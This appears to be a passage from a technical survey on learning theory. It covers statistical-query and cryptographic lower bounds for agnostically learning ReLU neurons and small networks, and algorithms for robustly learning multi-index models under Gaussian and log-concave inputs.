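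For correlational algorithms, the bound doesn't depend on any conjecture. Different parities are uncorrelated, so for any function g with E[g²] = 1, the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore have a correlation above τ with g, and answering the query g with 0 rules out only those. With τ = 10⁻⁴, which corresponds to 100 million examples, each query eliminates at most 10⁸ of the 2.6 × 10²³ candidates, so the search takes over 10¹⁵ queries. Gradient descent on the expected squared loss therefore can't always find the best ReLU neuron in polynomial time. Soltanolkotabi's guarantee for Gaussian inputs avoids this problem only because it assumes correct labels.

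Parities also show the limits of the SQ model. If no labels are flipped, each example is a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination can quickly find the hidden set from slightly more than 1,000 of these equations. An SQ algorithm would still need an enormous number of queries, because it can't use individual equations. Flipping a small share of the labels makes elimination fail, because it combines many equations and their errors build up. An SQ lower bound is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that a problem is hard.

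### The cost of reaching OPT + ε

Noisy parities can't give a much stronger bound, because trying all sets of k coordinates solves them in time of order d^k. Two 2020 papers raised the exponent from log(1/ε) to a power of 1/ε by using other constructions. At ε = 0.01, log(1/ε) is 4.6 and 1/ε is 100.

Diakonikolas and colleagues use labels that depend on a single hidden direction v but have the same simple averages as random labels. For example, the label y might be +1 when |v·x| > 0.674 and −1 otherwise. With Gaussian inputs, the averages of y and y·x are both zero, so neither reveals v. A ReLU neuron with weights 0.47·v still fits the labels somewhat better than always predicting zero, with a squared error of 0.89 instead of 1.

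An algorithm could find v in this example from averages of y times a quadratic polynomial. But if the label switches between +1 and −1 at more points along v, and those points are chosen carefully, the average of y times any polynomial of degree below k is zero. For two hidden directions at an angle φ, the correlation between their labels is then at most |cos φ|^k. Two random directions in 10,000 dimensions typically have |cos φ| of about 0.01. With k = 10, an algorithm testing the wrong direction would have to detect a correlation of about 10⁻²⁰, which takes about 10⁴⁰ examples.

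The advantage of the best ReLU neuron shrinks only as a power of 1/k, so k can be a power of 1/ε. For Gaussian inputs and ε not too small compared with 1/d, any SQ algorithm with error OPT + ε needs at least d^(c/ε^c′) queries with tolerance d^(−c/ε^c′), where c and c′ are positive constants. The best known algorithm takes time d^(poly(1/ε)), with an exponent polynomial in 1/ε, so the upper and lower bounds differ only in the power of 1/ε in the exponent. The gap is smaller for halfspaces, where the lower bound has an exponent of order 1/ε and the best known algorithm has one of order 1/ε².

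Goel, Gollakota and Klivans (2020), in *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients*, reach a similar conclusion by using a single-neuron learner to build a whole network. Suppose the labels are ±1 and their average at each input is the output of a two-layer network. The procedure fits one neuron to the current predictor's remaining error, adds a small multiple of it to the predictor, and repeats. When one neuron is being fitted, the contributions of all the others act as label noise that is far from random. If the learner could always come within ε of the best neuron, the procedure would learn the network. Learning such networks has a known SQ lower bound, so learning one neuron under arbitrary noise must be hard too.

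Goel and colleagues prove that a statistical-query algorithm needs either a tolerance below d^(−(1/ε)^b) or at least 2^(d^c)·ε queries, with b and c between 0 and ½. For a fixed ε and similar tolerances, this query bound is exponential in the dimension, while the other paper's is only polynomial. For the sigmoid activation, the exponent in the tolerance is only of order log²(1/ε). They also give algorithms showing that neither bound can be improved significantly.

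These results don't rule out an efficient algorithm outside the SQ model. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren, 2023) does, under the cryptographic assumption that a problem called Learning with Errors takes nearly exponential time to solve. The problem is to recover a secret list of numbers from linear equations modulo a whole number, each with a small error. Several modern encryption schemes rely on its difficulty.

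These results are compatible with the constant-factor algorithms for one neuron, because the hard data are so heavily corrupted that even the best neuron fits them badly. In the parity reduction, OPT is just below 0.42, while a neuron that always outputs zero has an error of 0.5. An algorithm can therefore meet a guarantee of 2·OPT on these data without learning anything.

The lower bounds limit how close the factor can get to 1. If the labels are ±1, OPT is at most 1, so an error of (1 + γ)·OPT + ε is at most OPT + γ + ε. An algorithm with this guarantee for every γ therefore appears to need a running time whose exponent of d grows as γ shrinks. The running time of the approximation scheme from the previous section has this form.

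### When the inputs can be anything

These lower bounds all assume Gaussian inputs. For arbitrary inputs, under a complexity assumption, no efficient algorithm can achieve even a constant-factor approximation (see the previous section).

*SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Single Neurons with Massart Noise* (2022) shows that, for efficient SQ algorithms, the ratio between the achievable error and OPT can grow without limit as the input dimension M grows. The inputs are lists of M zeros and ones, and the noise is limited at every input, so the adversary is weaker than one who can put errors anywhere. OPT is at most exp(−Ω((log M)^(8/9))), which shrinks almost as fast as a power of 1/M. But to get the squared error below an inverse power of log M, an SQ algorithm needs either more than polynomially many queries or answers more accurate than any polynomial number of examples can provide.

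The choice of activation also matters. For periodic activations, gradients contain almost no information about the weights even when all labels are correct, as the section on one neuron explained. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) studies a cosine neuron with Gaussian inputs and an adversary who shifts each label by a small bounded amount. It shows that any polynomial-time algorithm that predicted even slightly better than a trivial rule would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard, so the problem appears to be intractable for every efficient algorithm, not only gradient descent. The paper also proves that this hardness requires the noise, so gradient descent's failure with exact labels is a weakness of the method.

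### Several neurons are hard even with correct labels

Corruption is not the only reason that networks with many neurons are hard to learn. Consider eight ReLU neurons whose weight vectors have length 1 and point in directions 45° apart in one plane, with outer weights alternating between +1 and −1. Since σ(z) + σ(−z) = |z|, the network computes

y = |x₁| + |x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|/√2 − |x₁ − x₂|/√2.

With Gaussian inputs, the average of y times any polynomial of degree 3 or less is exactly zero, even though every label is correct. Only moments of degree 4 or higher reveal the plane. With 16 neurons spaced 22.5° apart, the degree must be at least 8. In 100 dimensions, there are about 4 million moments of degree 4 and 330 billion of degree 8.

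This doesn't contradict Zhong and colleagues' recovery theorem, which requires linearly independent weight vectors, because all eight vectors here lie in one plane. The alternating signs are also essential, because the neurons' contributions to the second-degree moments can't cancel if all outer weights are positive.

*Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2020) makes both observations rigorous for Gaussian inputs. It proves an SQ lower bound of d^(Ω(k)) for k neurons when the outer weights can have any sign. When the outer weights are all positive, it gives a polynomial-time algorithm for k up to about √(log d), even with random label noise. This still allows only a few neurons, since √(log d) is about 3.7 for a million dimensions.

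*Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (Goel, Gollakota and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar limit for gradient descent itself. For some two-layer networks with ReLU or sigmoid activations, gradient descent on the squared loss can't reach a small test error in polynomial time, even when the network supplies all the labels. For two-class labels, the result extends to every SQ algorithm.

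Real-valued labels offer a way around this limit. In the eight-neuron network, for example, about 0.3% of examples have a label above 1. The output is never more than 0.414 times the length of (x₁, x₂), so these inputs must extend unusually far in the hidden plane. Among them, x₁² and x₂² each average at least 2.9, while the square of every other coordinate still averages 1. Computing second-degree moments separately for different ranges of labels therefore reveals the plane.

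An adversary could try to hide the plane by setting every label beyond ±1 to zero. This introduces a mean squared error of only about 0.009, compared with a mean squared label of 0.117. But the labels between 0.5 and 1 would still reveal the plane, because x₁² and x₂² each average at least 1.45 among those examples. The adversary has to erase the evidence in every range of labels, and the budget for doing so determines what an algorithm can still learn.

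### Finding hidden directions one at a time

A multi-index model is a function that depends on its input only through K hidden directions. Every two-layer network with k neurons is one, with K at most k. The eight-neuron network has K = 2. If the learner can find these directions, it can ignore the other d − K dimensions and learn the remaining low-dimensional function by brute force.

Computing moments once may not reveal all the directions the label depends on. Suppose the label is the sign of x₁ when |x₁| ≥ 1, the sign of x₂ when x₁ is between 0 and 1, and the opposite of the sign of x₂ when x₁ is between −1 and 0. The average of y·x reveals x₁ but not x₂, because the contributions of x₂ from the two middle regions cancel. Once the learner has found x₁, it can split the data by the value of x₁ and find x₂, because the average of y·x₂ is positive in the first middle region and negative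 in the second. Second-degree moments would also find x₂ here, but for some Boolean functions no fixed degree is enough without such splitting.

This is the idea behind iterative subspace approximation, which Diakonikolas and colleagues developed for labels with finitely many values. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for Robustly Learning Real-valued Multi-index Models*, extend it to real-valued labels and the squared loss. The inputs must be Gaussian. The algorithm keeps a subspace V of directions found so far, which is empty at the start, and repeats these steps with fresh data:

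1. Divide V into small cubes and the range of labels into short intervals.
2. For each cube and interval, fit a polynomial of degree m that predicts from the remaining coordinates whether the label falls in that interval.
3. Average the products of these polynomials' slopes into one matrix, with more weight on cubes that contain more data. Its eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are the directions in which the labels still vary.
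4. Add those directions to V.

At the end, the algorithm divides V into cubes again and predicts the average label in each, so it outputs a lookup table rather than a neural network.

The method works if the adversary can't hide every remaining direction. Precisely, consider any labels whose mean squared difference from the true function is at most OPT + ε, and any subspace V. Either some function of the V-coordinates alone must already approximate the true function to within squared error τ, or some polynomial of degree at most m must reveal a new direction, given the label and the position in V. This has to hold in a non-negligible part of V. The final error is then at most τ + OPT + ε, and the number of examples and the running time are of order

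d^(O(m))·2^(poly(K/ε)),

where the polynomial also depends on m and on how strongly the new directions show up.

The extra term τ makes this guarantee compatible with the lower bounds for OPT + ε. Under heavy corruption, an adversary can hide a direction that would still improve the fit, unless the learner uses polynomials of very high degree. For example, for a single ReLU neuron with weights w\* of length 1, the average of y·(w\*·x) is ½ when the labels are correct. Errors with a mean square of ¼, half that of the correct labels, can reduce this average to zero. For fixed m, τ therefore can't always be close to zero.

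With correct labels, or with noise independent of the input, the complexity falls to d^(O(m))·2^(poly(K))·(1/ε)^(O(K)). The labels then contain no information about irrelevant directions, so the algorithm adds only relevant directions to V, up to sampling error. An adversary can make the labels depend on irrelevant directions too. The algorithm can't distinguish these from the relevant ones, so it keeps them all, and the number of cubes grows exponentially with the dimension of V. For fixed m and K, corruption makes the complexity exponential rather than polynomial in 1/ε, but doesn't change how it depends on d. Corruption can also require a larger m, because the polynomials have to work for every permitted labelling.

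The exponent m is close to the best possible. Suppose that for some subspace V, once the label and the position in V are fixed, the input's coordinates outside V have the same moments as a Gaussian up to degree m. Rotating the hidden directions at random around V then changes almost no query's answer, so an SQ algorithm can't distinguish the data from inputs whose coordinates outside V have nothing to do with the labels. Achieving a much smaller error than the best predictor that uses only V requires either exponentially many queries or a tolerance corresponding to about d^(m/2) examples. This lower bound applies even when every label is correct.

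For ReLU networks of any depth without biases, second-degree moments are enough. If the network's output changes at most L times as fast as its input, and its first layer depends on K directions, the paper gives an algorithm that needs d²·2^(O(K³L²/ε²)) examples. The algorithm's complexity doesn't depend on the number of neurons, whereas that of the best earlier algorithm was exponential in the network's size. However, Diakonikolas and colleagues state this result only for correct labels. The algorithm is also far from practical, since with K = 2, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the second factor in the number of examples is 2⁸⁰⁰ even if the hidden constant is 1.

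### Random noise with more than two classes

Diakonikolas and colleagues have guarantees under adversarial noise for labels with finitely many values. One guarantee covers classifiers that compute a weighted sum for each of K classes and pick the class with the largest sum, as the last layer of many networks does. The algorithm reaches an error of C·OPT + ε using a number of examples proportional to d·2^(poly(K/ε)). For intersections of K halfspaces, the simplest two-layer networks with threshold neurons, the error is K·OPT + ε, up to logarithmic factors in the first term.

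Reaching OPT + ε can be hard here even when the errors are random. With two classes, random flips at a fixed rate are mostly harmless, but with more classes, random errors can make different mixtures of classes produce the same distribution of labels. Suppose there are four classes and half the labels in each are correct. The wrong labels in classes 1 and 2 are 3 or 4 with equal probability, and those in classes 3 and 4 are 1 or 2 with equal probability. Each label then appears a quarter of the time in a region with equal amounts of classes 1 and 2, and also in a region with equal amounts of classes 3 and 4.

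Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that under random noise of this general kind, a statistical query (SQ) algorithm needs complexity d^(Ω(K)) to get within 1/poly(K) of OPT. Under the same noise, a constant-factor guarantee is achievable with complexity only poly(d)·(1/ε)^(poly(K)).

### Inputs that aren't Gaussian

Two papers from 2026 relax the Gaussian assumption for two-class problems. One of them, *Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2026), allows any log-concave input distribution. For any two-class function of K halfspaces, including a two-layer network of threshold neurons, its algorithm reaches an error of (1 + c)·OPT + ε for any fixed c > 0. The number of examples is polynomial in d/ε for fixed K and c, and the running time grows only slightly faster than polynomially in 1/ε. The result was new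 even for intersections of two halfspaces with correct labels.

The algorithm uses boosting, which combines many rules that are each only slightly better than guessing. After each round, boosting gives more weight to the examples that the current combination misclassifies. The reweighted input distribution is generally no longer log-concave, so a learner that relies on log-concavity would no longer be valid. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore divide the space into convex regions so that, in most of them, reweighting barely changes the low-degree moments. In such a region, a low-degree polynomial predicts the label slightly better than chance, and combining these polynomials gives the rule for that round.

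The paper also makes progress on learning halfspaces whose boundary need not pass through the origin, a problem that Wang and colleagues describe as a major obstacle. For log-concave inputs, the best earlier polynomial-time algorithm guaranteed an error of about √OPT. The new algorithm, also polynomial-time, achieves an error of order OPT, up to logarithmic factors. A slower version removes the logarithmic factors, but its running time grows slightly faster than polynomially in 1/ε.

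*Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) replaces log-concavity with the condition that events that are rare under a Gaussian are also rare under the input distribution. A Gaussian with a shifted centre qualifies, for example, although the algorithm becomes less efficient as the shift grows. The algorithm divides the space into strips that are narrow in a few directions and unrestricted in the others. In almost all the strips that matter, the low-degree moments in the unrestricted directions are close to those of a Gaussian, so more efficient Gaussian approximations apply there.

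This reduces the exponent of d for functions of k halfspaces from exp(O((k/c)⁴)) to about k⁵/c⁴. For k = 2 and c = 0.4, ignoring constants and logarithms, the exponent falls from e⁶²⁵ to 1,250. That is still far too large in practice, but an SQ lower bound shows that the exponent must grow as a power of 1/c even for Gaussian inputs. For one halfspace, the correct order is 1/c². Both papers cover only functions with finitely many output values, so their guarantees don't apply to ReLU networks with real-valued outputs.

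### What gradient descent can use

None of these algorithms for several hidden directions trains a network by gradient descent. They compute moments and eigenvectors, divide the space, and return a table or a combination of polynomials. Gradient descent on the squared loss with fresh data uses labels only through correlations, so it can't directly compare examples that have large labels with examples that have small ones. That comparison revealed the hidden plane of the eight-neuron network.

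A random starting vector of length 1 in d dimensions has an overlap of order 1/√d with the hidden plane. For the eight-neuron network, the first useful moment has degree 4, so the part of the correlation gradient that points into the plane is of order d^(−3/2), or 0.001 in 100 dimensions. For 16 neurons, it is of order d^(−7/2), or 10⁻⁷ in 100 dimensions. Even a small correlation between the label errors and an irrelevant direction could outweigh this part of the gradient.

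Gradient-based guarantees exist for some special cases, including earlier methods cited by Diakonikolas and colleagues for learning multiclass linear classifiers under random noise. The complexity of these methods grows as a power of 1/s, where s is the smallest singular value of the table of probabilities that noise changes one class into another. In the four-class example, s is zero because the mixture of classes 1 and 2 produces the same distribution of labels as the mixture of classes 3 and 4, so these guarantees don't apply.

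The four-cluster result of Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett gives a guarantee for gradient-based training under adversarial noise with two hidden directions. But it relies on inputs being tightly clustered around those directions, and Gaussian inputs aren't.
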